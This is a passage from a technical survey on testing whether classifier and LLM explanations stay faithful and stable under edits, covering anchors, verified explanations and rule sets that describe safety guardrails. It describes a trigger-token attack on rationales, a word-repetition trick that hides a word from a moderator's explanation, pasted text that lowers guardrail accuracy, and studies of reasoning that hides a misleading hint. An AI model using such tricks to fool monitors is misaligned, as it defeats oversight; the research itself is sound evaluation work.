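After the attack, the passage contained about 13 trigger tokens, while the passages that people marked in these reviews average 26 tokens in total. The model mostly dropped words that people had not marked, so a reader would still see most of the relevant ones, mixed with nonsense such as "time this same the". This could make a reader distrust the system, which is the attack's stated aim, but it would hardly convince anyone of a false reason. The edit is also large, adding 25 tokens, or about 17%, to an average beer review. Inserting 25 random words instead would show how much of the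 damage comes from the choice of triggers.

Triggers found on one model worked almost as well on others, so the weakness is not specific to one model. Using BERT as the encoder, training on passages people had marked, and adversarial training all failed to prevent the damage. Zhang, Kong and colleagues recommend testing the prediction and the passage separately under several attacks, developing defences, and agreeing on benchmarks. They also want better measures, because a passage can shift without much change in its overlap with the one people marked.

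### Comparing two written explanations

Counting shared words doesn't reliably show whether two explanations give the same reasons. Suppose an LLM explains the shop label with "The customer is unhappy about delivery and service", and after a typo in the message it writes "The message reports a late order and rude staff". These sentences share only "the" and "and", but they give much the same reasons. "The customer wants a refund" and "The customer wants no refund" differ by one word and contradict each other.

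One alternative is an entailment test, in which a model predicts whether one text follows from another. If each explanation follows from the other, the reasons match. In the shop example, the second sentence probably implies the first but not the reverse, because "unhappy about delivery" doesn't mean that the order was late. The test would therefore count the reasons as different even though only the level of detail had changed. The other option is to ask an LLM judge whether the reasons are the same, but the answer depends on which LLM is used and how it is prompted.

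*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much faithfulness scores can vary with the judge. Three automatic judges checked whether models' written reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint, in 10,276 cases where the models had changed their answer to match it. A search for fixed phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the same search backed by a panel of LLMs in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel's figure was 97.3% and Sonnet's was 53.9%. Most of this gap arose because the phrase search counted any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the models under one judge and seventh under another.

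A tester can correct for a judge's errors if she knows how common they are. Let t be the true share of explanations that changed, f the share of unchanged pairs that the judge calls different, and m the share of changed pairs that it misses. The judge then reports

observed = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

Suppose the explanation really changes in 10% of pairs (t), and the judge reports a change in 15% of the unchanged pairs (f) and misses 20% of the real changes (m). The judge would then report changes in 21.5% of pairs, and most of those reports would be false. The true rate can be recovered as t = (observed − f)/(1 − m − f), but people need to label a sample of pairs to estimate f and m. The tester should also have the judge compare two explanations of the same unedited text, because an LLM may give different reasons each time it runs.

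Numeric ratings can be compared without a judge. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had four LLMs rate how aversive their situation was before and after they used a tool called "reset_state", which did nothing to the task. Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 at the next step, and GPT-5.1's fell from 2.08 to 1.72. A change in framing alone can therefore shift a model's self-reports. This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because the models were not explaining labels.

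### Edits that are too weak to count

Many researchers check a model's written explanation against its behaviour by altering the text or the reasoning and seeing whether the label changes as the explanation implies. Labels are easy to compare, but the tester must know whether the edit should have changed the label. If the explanation cites lateness and rudeness, changing "late" to "early" still leaves a complaint about rude staff, so an unchanged label is no evidence against the explanation.

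Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) grade edits on a four-point scale in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*. The shop examples here are invented.

| Strength | Effect on the reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or too little to matter | "late" becomes "delayed" |
| 1 | Small, and the label keeps its support | "late" becomes "early" |
| 2 | The label loses support, but no other label clearly gains it | "I have received my order." |
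| 3 | Support clearly moves to another label | "My order was early and your support was lovely." |

They then compute a separate flip rate for each strength s. Here it counts changes in the model's answer, whereas for word scores it counted changes in the top word:

FR(s) = (edits of strength s that change the answer) / (all edits of strength s).

A consistent model should have a high FR(3) and an FR(0) near zero.

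Le and colleagues applied the scale to an existing set of multiple-choice questions in which GPT-4o mini had added a mistake to one step of a model's chain of thought. More than half of these edits had a strength of 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. Suppose 8% of the edits have a strength of 3 and a perfectly consistent model changes its answer only for those. A tester who assumed that every edit was that strong would conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning 92% of the time.

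An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the strength of the edits. On 192 edits, its grades correlated at about 0.89 with a human annotator's, while the distance between sentence embeddings had almost no correlation with the human grades. This fits the earlier evidence that sentence encoders miss factual changes. However, the judge sometimes confused strengths 2 and 3, and strong edits to the reasoning were rare, so FR(3) is the least certain figure.

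The four small LLMs that Le and colleagues tested reacted more to edited questions than to edited reasoning. On science questions, Llama 3 8B changed its answer after 84% of strong edits to the question but only 29% of strong edits to its reasoning. Le and colleagues therefore advise comparing models only under the same kind of edit. The lower figure may not be a fault, because ignoring a false step is reasonable when the model can already answer correctly. A clearer problem is that edits that should not have mattered changed many answers. The rate of these changes, FR(0), was often above 20% for edited questions. In a stability test, those cases would fail the same-label filter, and the tester should report how many there were.

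### Predicting the label of a nearby text

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. An LLM predicts another model's answer to an altered input, once without the explanation of the original answer and once with it. The score is

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

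If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, and the score is 30%.

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs, mostly written descriptions of patients, employees and bank customers with a yes-or-no label. The altered inputs were mostly real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the broken text that word deletion produces. Scores ranged from 11 to 37%. Between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women in the scenario swapped places, its answer changed to swerving.

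These results are encouraging, but most of the benefit does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful, lowering scores by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen family, for example). Random variation in the answers doesn't explain the remaining errors. Even with that variation, Qwen3-32B could have scored up to 77.8%, but it scored 35.6%.

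People benefit less from the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If the 700 predictions in each condition were independent, the 95% interval for the accuracy gain would run from about −3 to +7 points, so there may be no gain. The rise in confidence is more worrying. One participant abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which did not settle the question about police officers.

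Explanations appeared to help LLM judges in the same study much more, raising accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, and refusals counted as wrong. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 48% to 81%, mainly because it guessed in 91% of cases instead of 57%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If each refusal counted as half right, the average for a coin toss, the gain would shrink from 33 points to 16. The judges' predictions matched people's in only about 60% of cases, so they are poor substitutes for human readers.

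A model can also explain a label by proposing an edit that would change it, which the tester can check by classifying the edited text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the model was asked to name the key evidence first, its edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked, but the edits changed the label less often. A successful edit shows one way to change the label, and others may reveal more about the original decision.

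### The case against testing with similar inputs

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that testing explanations by editing the input suits LLMs badly. The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. A missing comma can change an answer, so the model may treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. Deleting words is also unreliable, because an LLM may still assign a sentiment after every emotional word is gone, or refuse to answer because the text is damaged. They propose paying more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions.

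The advice to repeat runs and measure sensitivity to the prompt is sound, but it is a way to improve tests with similar inputs, not a reason to abandon them. Readers need to know if a comma changes the model's stated reasons but not its label, whether or not its actual reasoning also changed. Such a change does not by itself prove that the explanation is unfaithful, because that conclusion assumes that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning. Usefulness cannot replace faithfulness either, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept.

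### Asking a model to state its rule

A model's written explanation is easiest to check when the tester knows the rule for classifying the inputs. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset built for this purpose. It contains 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", which apply to strings of five words.

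Ordinary examples often fit several rules. If a model has learned "contains 'dog'", only an input with "DOG" can show whether it ignores capitals. Sherburn and colleagues altered inputs in 15 ways, such as replacing "paris" with "parisian" or moving a word to another position. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the model uses the intended rule, because it might also respond to a word that nobody tested.

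After further training, GPT-3 followed ten of the rules with over 90% accuracy on both ordinary and altered inputs. Asked to state them in its own words, it failed in all 200 attempts. After training on correct statements of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. Given labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly in 72% of cases for the three kinds of rule it followed best. This task is easier because the model can infer the rule from the examples without any information about its own processing. All these models are now obsolete.

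Later models do better at describing what they have learned. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between products on behalf of 100 imaginary buyers. Each buyer had random weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat, and the training data showed only the buyers' choices. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights implied by their later choices. Training the models on accurate reports for other buyers raised the correlation to about 0.75. Before any of this training, the correlation was near zero, so the trained models were not simply guessing what people usually prefer. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

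Putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) told classifiers to assign a certain label whenever a note mentioned a code word. Models with at least 3 billion parameters complied in 85 to 96% of cases overall. They did well on decoys and near-synonyms, but were right in only 28 to 31% of cases where the code word appeared inside a longer word, such as "velvet" in "velvetwood". An explanation that repeated the prompt's rule would be wrong about most of those texts.

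### Which test to use

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Passage that the model classifies from | Insert irrelevant words, both random and chosen by a search. Measure how many of them the model selects and how much of the original passage it keeps. |
| Reasoning written before the label | Change a step and report the flip rate for each strength of edit. |
| Reasons written after the label | Have people predict the labels of real, similar texts with and without the reasons. |
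| Proposed edit that would change the label | Classify the edited text several times. |
| Stated rule | Find inputs on which the rule and its closest rivals give different labels. |

Most of these tests measure whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour. To measure how stable written reasons are, the tester also needs to compare the reasons the model gives for a text with those it gives for label-preserving paraphrases of that text. An automated judge with known error rates can do most of the comparing, but a person should read the pairs it marks as different.

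## Rules that explain a single decision

A rule that a model generates to explain its own decision may be wrong, because the model has little reliable information about its own workings. An anchor avoids this problem because a separate program finds the rule by querying the classifier many times. For the shop message "Refund my order, it was late and your support was rude", the program might return the anchor "refund and late" with a precision of 0.97. That figure covers only the kinds of edit the program tried, so the rule may still fail under other typos or rewording.

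### Precision, coverage and the search

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define the two main quantities as

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), with z drawn from D(z | A),

cov(A) = P( z contains A ), with z drawn from D(z).

Here x is the text, f gives the classifier's label, and D is a distribution of edited versions of x. D(z | A) is D restricted to versions that contain every word of the anchor A. The program searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is very probably at least 0.95.

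Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, worked out what D is in the official code. By default, the program keeps each word outside the anchor with probability one half and otherwise replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word. The shop message has 11 words, nine of them outside the anchor, so there are 2⁹ = 512 masked versions. A precision of 0.97 means the classifier labels 497 of them "complaint".

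An anchor's coverage is calculated on masked copies of the text. Masking keeps each word half the time, so every two-word anchor has a coverage of 0.25, whether its words are common or rare. Coverage therefore doesn't show how many customers' messages contain both "refund" and "late", which one has to count in an archive.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. With invented precisions, it might go as follows.

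| Words kept | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| refund | 0.90 |
| rude | 0.88 |
| late | 0.84 |
| refund, rude | 0.98 |
| refund, late | 0.97 |
| late, rude | 0.93 |

No single word reaches 0.95, but two pairs do. They have the same coverage, so the program may return either.

The program estimates these precisions from samples and uses most of its queries on the rules that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best rules in each round, so one poor early choice does not decide the result. With the settings Ribeiro and colleagues used, each round tolerates an error of 0.1 in precision, which is more than the gap between "refund" and "late" in the table. Sampling is unnecessary for a message this short, because querying all 2,048 masked versions gives the exact precision of every possible rule. A fixed way of breaking ties then makes the anchor repeatable.

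### Precision for one kind of edit

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) points out that precision is a robustness probability, the chance that the label stays the same after an edit drawn from D. Masking never produces a typo or a paraphrase, so those edits have probability zero under D and cannot affect the precision. An anchor could have a precision of 1.00 under masking even if every typo in the remaining words changed the label.

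Ribeiro and colleagues' paper also described a more natural D, which replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the official code did not offer this option as of February 2023, although users could have a language model choose the replacements. The *Anchors* documentation for Alibi, another software library, lists all three options.

The choice of replacement changes the rule. In one of Alibi's examples, a negative review of a film that is "visually flashy but narratively opaque", the anchor needs more words to guarantee the label when the replacements are similar words instead of a placeholder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) found the same tendency in classifiers trained to select their own sufficient words. On film reviews, random replacements led to larger sets than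 a fixed mask did, because a random word is more likely than a mask to push the label the other way.

### Three ways for a rule to fail

The table tests "refund and late" on the shop message. The labels are invented.

| Edit | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "late" becomes "alte" | complaint | The rule no longer applies |
| "late" becomes "delayed" | complaint | The rule no longer applies |
| "was late" becomes "was not late" | question | The rule applies and is wrong |
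| None, but the program runs again | complaint | The new rule is "refund and rude" |

After the typo, the rule makes no prediction for this message, so it is useless here but not wrong. The same is true after "delayed", but a member of staff may read "delayed" as "late" and assume that the rule still holds. She is then using a broader rule, "refund and any word for lateness", whose precision nobody has measured.

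Adding "not" produces a real counterexample. Both words in the rule are still present, so the rule predicts "complaint", but the classifier returns "question". The counterexample holds even though "question" is a poor label for this message, because the rule describes what the classifier does, not what the customer meant. Masking could not have revealed this counterexample because it only removes words.

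This case also shows why tests of rules must drop the same-label filter. An anchor is a claim that the label will stay the same, so only edits that change the label can refute it.

Both rules pass the threshold, so the second run does not show that either is wrong. It does show that "late" was not essential, which a reader would not know from the first rule alone.

These failures should be counted separately. Suppose a tester makes 200 realistically edited copies of the message. Both anchor words survive in 130, and the label stays the same in 117 of those. The rule then applies to 65% of the edited texts, and its precision on them is 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.95. Both numbers are more useful than the 0.97 from masking. An overall success rate of 117 in 200 would hide that 70 of the 83 failures are texts to which the rule doesn't apply.

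Empty anchors, which are rules with no words, should also be counted separately, because typos can't affect them and they explain nothing. According to Alibi's documentation, the program returns an empty anchor when the label hardly ever changes, whichever words it masks. This can happen if one label dominates the training data. A moderation filter that labels nearly everything harmless would often produce such rules.

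### What anchors pick, and how much runs differ

Lopardo and colleagues checked whether anchors find the right words by analysing classifiers simple enough to read directly. For a linear classifier, the anchor adds the words that contribute most to the label, weighted by their rarity, until the rule is precise enough. An idealised program that checks every possible rule never includes a word that the classifier ignores, although the standard program sometimes does.

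Repeating a word can remove it from the anchor even though the classifier still requires it. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is correctly "very and good". If "very" occurs m times, masking removes every copy with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the rule "good" alone has a precision of 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. With four copies, this is 0.9375, which is too low for an anchor. With five, it is 0.969, so the anchor becomes "good" alone. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed the effect in 100 runs of the official program.

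An author could exploit this by repeating a word to keep it out of the rule that a moderator sees. This would not work with LIME, because it deletes all copies of a word together.

The standard program also chooses arbitrarily when several short rules pass the threshold. Lopardo and colleagues ran it ten times on each positive review in a set, using a logistic classifier whose most important words are known. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the words in the anchor and the same number of the classifier's most important words.

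| Reviews | All positive reviews | Classifier's probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The agreement is worst when the classifier is confident. Such a text keeps its label until many words are removed, so many different small sets of words are enough to keep the label, and the program picks one more or less at random. The shop message, at 0.94, is one such text. Three neural networks showed much the same pattern. These figures compare anchors with the truth rather than with each other, so they could also be low if every run returned the same wrong words.

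In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) measured how much anchors vary on tabular data. They took 100 records from each of three tables, made 50 slightly noisy copies of each, and counted the different anchors.

| Table | Different anchors per record | Different rules from their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Compas (criminal records) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nhanesi (health survey) | 6.8 | 1.1 |
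| Attrition (employees) | 14 | 1.1 |

On Compas, repeated runs with no added noise still produced an average of seven different anchors. Most of the apparent sensitivity to noise therefore came from variation between runs.

The number of rules varies widely around these averages from record to record. Amoukou and Brunel report standard deviations of 58 to 139, which are impossible for counts between 1 and 50. (With an average of 10, the standard deviation can't exceed about 19.) The figures are probably variances. If so, the standard deviation for Compas is about 9, so some records had only a few rules and others had dozens.

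This instability can also arise in text, because the program still has to choose among several sufficient rules, but the numbers from tables don't carry over. Values in a table are grouped into ranges such as "age 28 to 37", and a little noise can push a value across a boundary. Words have no close equivalent to this. On the other hand, a long review has far more features than a table with 14 columns, and probably more interchangeable rules. The count is also strict, because it treats two rules that differ in one condition the same as two with nothing in common.

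Repeating the runs is slow. On IMDB reviews, Lopardo and Garreau found that an anchor for a simple logistic classifier took 34 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for LIME. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MAnchors* that an anchor can take hours in some settings and that the queries become costly when the classifier is a commercial LLM. Their program stores unfinished rules from earlier texts. For a new text, it retrieves the rule from the most similar earlier text, replaces its words with the closest ones in the new text, and adds more words until the rule is precise enough. For Llama 3 8B, this was nearly nine times as fast.

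Reusing earlier rules could also spoil a stability test. If the program has just explained the original message, it will probably start from the rule it found there when it explains the edited copy, in which "delayed" replaces "late". The two anchors would then match partly because the program reused the first rule. The tester should clear the memory between runs.

### Anchors that contradict each other

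Two anchors conflict if they predict different labels and one input can satisfy both. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because every anchor has high precision. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the original experiments on three tables (income, reoffending and loans) with four kinds of classifier. They generated anchors for all the validation records and used a logic solver to check every pair with different predictions for conflicts.

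All 12 combinations contained conflicts. The share of opposing pairs that conflicted ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on reoffending data, to 9.38%, for logistic regression on loan data. These are conflicts in principle, because the solver checks only whether a record could satisfy both rules, not whether such a record exists.

For text, checking whether two anchors can apply to the same message would be pointless, because they always can. Anchors only require words to be present, never absent. One anchor might predict "complaint" when a message contains "refund" and "late", while an anchor from another customer's message predicts "praise" when it contains "thanks" and "great". A message that begins "Thanks for the great support, but please refund my late order" satisfies both, so at least one rule is wrong whichever label the classifier chooses.

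To estimate how often real messages satisfy two opposing anchors, a tester can collect the anchors for a few hundred messages and search the archive for texts that match both. If the archive already holds the classifier's labels, the search takes no new queries.

High precision doesn't prevent such conflicts because the program measures each anchor's precision on edited versions of one text, not on other customers' messages. The rule may still work well on those messages. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 26 students predicted a classifier's output on new records about people's incomes. After seeing one anchor, they answered in 43% of cases and were right every time. After seeing one LIME explanation, they answered in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. The students recognised when the rule did not apply, which is an advantage of rules over scores. The study did not include text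 classification or edited inputs.

### Explanations with a guarantee

A precision of 0.97 leaves room for exceptions. To remove them, La Malfa and colleagues look for words that fix the label whatever the other words become, within set bounds. Each word w outside the explanation may move anywhere in a region B(w) around its embedding. A set of words E is a robust explanation if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t),

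where t is the text, x its embedding and M the classifier. B_E(t) contains every version that keeps the words in E and moves the others within their regions. The whole text always qualifies, so the method gives each word a cost C(w) and minimises the total:

E* = arg min Σ C(w), summed over the words w in E, where E must be robust.

The result is an optimal robust explanation, which is the smallest robust set of words if every word is weighted equally. Its precision is 1 under any distribution of edits that stays within the bounds.

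Each region is either a ball of radius ε around the word's embedding or the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k nearest words.

The calculation uses a verifier, a program that either proves that no permitted change alters the label or returns a counterexample. If a counterexample changes only "late" and "rude", every robust explanation must contain at least one of those two words. The method collects these requirements and always tests the set of words with the lowest total weight that meets them all. An invented run on the shop message shows the process.

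| Words held fixed | Words changed in the counterexample |
|---|---|
| None | refund, late, rude |
| refund | late, rude |
| rude | refund, late |
| late | refund, rude |
| refund, late | rude, support |
| refund, rude | No counterexample exists |

No single word meets all the requirements, so "refund and rude" is one of the smallest possible answers. With wide bounds, this method often failed to finish until La Malfa and colleagues added a search for counterexamples that change very few words, since these rule out more sets. Their other algorithm instead looks for the largest set of words that can vary without changing the prediction. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of words.

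The same method can repair an anchor by keeping its words and adding the fewest others needed to make the rule robust. In the example, "refund and late" fails when "rude" and "support" change. Adding "rude" repairs it, but the repaired rule has three words, one more than the best explanation found from scratch. Repair is worthwhile if staff already use the anchor.

An auditor can also exclude certain words, such as proper names, from the explanation. If no robust explanation exists without the names, then changing only the names, within the bounds, can change the label. La Malfa and colleagues found such a case in a film review that mentions Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor.

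Their test of ordinary anchors gave striking results. The classifiers were small fully connected and convolutional networks.

| Classifier and texts | Average precision of anchors | Share that were robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

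The two columns differ so much because a single bad point anywhere in the region makes an anchor fail the robustness test, while precision averages over typical edits. The samples were small (12.5% and 7.5% are consistent with counts of 5 and 3 out of 40), but the gap is too large to be chance. Masking does not explain it either, because these anchors came from replacements proposed by a language model.

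### Edits that a writer can make

Many of those bad points may correspond to no text, because a box around 15 word embeddings is mostly empty space. A customer could not type a counterexample that lies in one of its corners. The low percentages therefore overstate how easily a writer could make an anchor fail.

A successful proof is more informative than a failed one because the box contains the k nearest words. If the label holds throughout the box, it holds for every combination of those words, including "delayed" if it is among the neighbours of "late". But La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the classification task, which places words that favour the same label close together. The neighbours of "late" might therefore include "broken", even though the two are not synonyms.

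The guarantee does not cover other edits. A misspelled word may have no embedding near the original, and an inserted "not" shifts every later word by one position. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses a bound better suited to typos. A proof with such a bound would cover changes a typist can make, because Levenshtein distance counts the characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

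Wide bounds also make the explanations useless. With balls of radius 0.1, the smallest robust explanation of "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already the entire text.

The main obstacle to wider use is the size of current models. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) puts the limit for optimal explanations at networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, the simple units that make up many networks. On image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs, hours of computation per image produced no counterexamples. BERT-base has 36,864 comparable units per token, plus attention layers.

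Later methods, in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *FAME* (2026), reduce the work by looking only for a minimal explanation, one from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A smaller explanation may still exist. A program can find a minimal explanation by trying to drop each feature in turn, which takes 11 checks for the shop message. There appears to be no published method that proves explanations of this kind for a text classifier as large as BERT, let alone an LLM.

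For short messages, a tester can get a more modest guarantee for any classifier that gives repeatable labels by testing every combination of chosen edits. If she keeps "refund" and "rude" fixed, three content words remain. Allowing 15 replacements for each, including misspellings, gives 16³ = 4,096 versions of the message, counting the original words. If the classifier labels them all "complaint", the rule holds for every combination on her lists. Also testing each version with "not" inserted in each of the 12 possible places brings the total to 53,248 queries.

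## Rule sets and summaries of the whole classifier

An anchor explains only one decision, so an auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats thousands of texts needs rules for the whole classifier. In the shop's list, for example, "refund" or "rude" means "complaint", "thanks" means "praise", and anything else is a "question". When texts are edited, such rules may give more wrong labels or stop matching the classifier, and a program that extracts rules from the edited texts may produce different ones.

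These problems need separate tests because each can occur without the others. The table applies the shop's list to three invented edits of the message "Refund my order, it was late and your support was rude." The correct label is always "complaint".

| Edit | Classifier | Rules | Rules correct? | Rules match the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund" and "rude" misspelled | complaint | question | No | No |
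| "Refund", "rude" and "late" misspelled | question | question | No | Yes |
| Unrelated text pasted before and after | question | complaint | Yes | No |

In the last row, the rules give the correct label but the classifier doesn't, so the rules misdescribe it. This would help the shop if it used the rules to sort its messages, but an auditor who relied on them would miss the classifier's mistake.

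The table can't show whether extraction would produce the same rules if the texts were edited. To find out, a tester has to edit the texts the program learned the rules from and run it again.

### Rules from words and rules from concepts

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, build rules from single words. Their method, GELPE, runs one explainer, such as LIME, on many texts and reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "refunds" and "refund" count as one. It combines each word's scores for each label and keeps the highest-scoring words, along with pairs of them that occur within five tokens of each other. It then turns each text into a row of ones and zeros showing which of these words and pairs the text contains. GELPE trains a decision tree to predict the classifier's labels from these rows and turns each leaf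 into a rule. The rules are ordered, and each applies only if none of the rules above it does.

A typo in a listed word changes that word's entry from one to zero. If the shop's list came from GELPE, "refnud" would no longer trigger the rule for "refund", but "rude" would still get the message labelled a complaint. A second typo, in "rude", would change the rules' label.

The choice of explainer probably matters too. Agiollo and colleagues applied seven explainers to BERT classifiers on nine datasets and found that most agreed only loosely on which words were important. Different explainers would therefore give the tree different words.

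*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) uses broader concepts instead of words to explain guardrails, which are LLMs that label a text "harmful" or "harmless". In one example, a guardrail wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. The first four steps below, a method called CLoVE, explain that single decision. The last three, called GloVE, combine many such explanations into rules.

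1. A separate LLM proposes concepts in favour of each label. For "harmful" it suggests "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", and for "harmless" it suggests "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the guardrail towards each label: "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. An LLM acting as a verifier discards any concept that these words don't support.
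4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.
5. GloVE pools the concepts from all the texts in a graph and links those that appeared on opposite sides of the same explanation.
6. It groups similar concepts, and an LLM proposes several names for each group. FactReasoner, a program that estimates whether one statement follows from another, picks the name that the most concepts in the group imply. Concepts that imply it strongly enough merge under that name, and their links move with them.
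7. After several rounds, each remaining concept becomes a rule, such as "harmful IF violence DESPITE cooking, fiction" (an invented example).

The checks in this process are weaker than they sound. CLoVE's published algorithm only asks an LLM whether a list of words supports a concept, and that list comes from LIME, so it can vary between runs. The algorithm never removes a concept and queries the guardrail again, although Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that the concepts are enough to flip the guardrail's decision. FactReasoner checks that a name fits the concepts it replaces, but not that the guardrail uses the name or those concepts. Its guarantee also weakens with every round of merging. If each merge requires a probability of at least 0.9, the factor in the published bound falls to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, after five rounds.

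According to the paper, a rule with a DESPITE clause applies only if the text contains the main concept and at least one of the conflicting concepts. Read literally, the rule "harmful IF violence DESPITE cooking, fiction" does not apply to a violent request that mentions neither cooking nor fiction, but it would apply if a recipe were pasted around the same request.

The table shows how often each rule set gave the same label as the guardrail on unedited text, which is its fidelity.

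| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE clearly describes Granite Guardian better than GELPE does, but the results for Llama Guard are mixed. The highest fidelity scores mean little because they come from HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. If a guardrail flags 97% of them, the single rule "always harmful" has a fidelity of 0.97. Equal fidelity can also hide large differences. On BeaverTails with Llama Guard, both methods have a fidelity of 0.73, but GELPE's F1 score is 0.16 and GloVE's is 0.70. A score as low as GELPE's means its rules hardly ever agree with the guardrail on one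 of the two labels.

Gajcin et al. asked 18 colleagues to predict a guardrail's labels for ten prompts from XSTest. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those who saw GELPE's, 58%. No group worked without rules, so it is unclear whether the rules helped.

### A test that measured only accuracy

To test robustness, Gajcin and colleagues took 100 texts from each of the five datasets in the table. An LLM rewrote them by pasting unrelated content before and after the text, expanding the text, or replacing words with synonyms. Four simpler edits removed spaces, inserted punctuation, changed the case of letters or swapped words. The team left two other datasets out of the paraphrase test because the LLM often refused to rewrite their harmful content.

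The paper reports how much accuracy drops from the original texts to the edited ones, for both the guardrail and GloVE's rules. The rules' accuracy never fell by more than 0.10, and Gajcin and colleagues conclude that the rules are highly robust. This result shows that the rules stay about as correct as before, but it doesn't show whether they still match the guardrail.

The published figures are enough to show that in some cases they don't. Write M for the guardrail and R for the rules. When the two give the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from texts on which they disagree:

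acc(M) − acc(R) = P(only M is right) − P(only R is right).

The share of texts on which they disagree is therefore at least as large as the accuracy gap, which gives

fidelity ≤ 1 − |acc(M) − acc(R)|.

On unedited OpenAIMod texts, the guardrail Granite Guardian was 0.01 more accurate than the rules. When the LLM added unrelated text, the guardrail's accuracy fell by 0.29 and the rules' rose by 0.04. The rules were then 0.32 more accurate than the guardrail, so their fidelity was at most 0.68, compared with 0.83 before, and they described the guardrail less well even though they classified the texts more accurately.

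The same calculation gives an upper limit for other edits.

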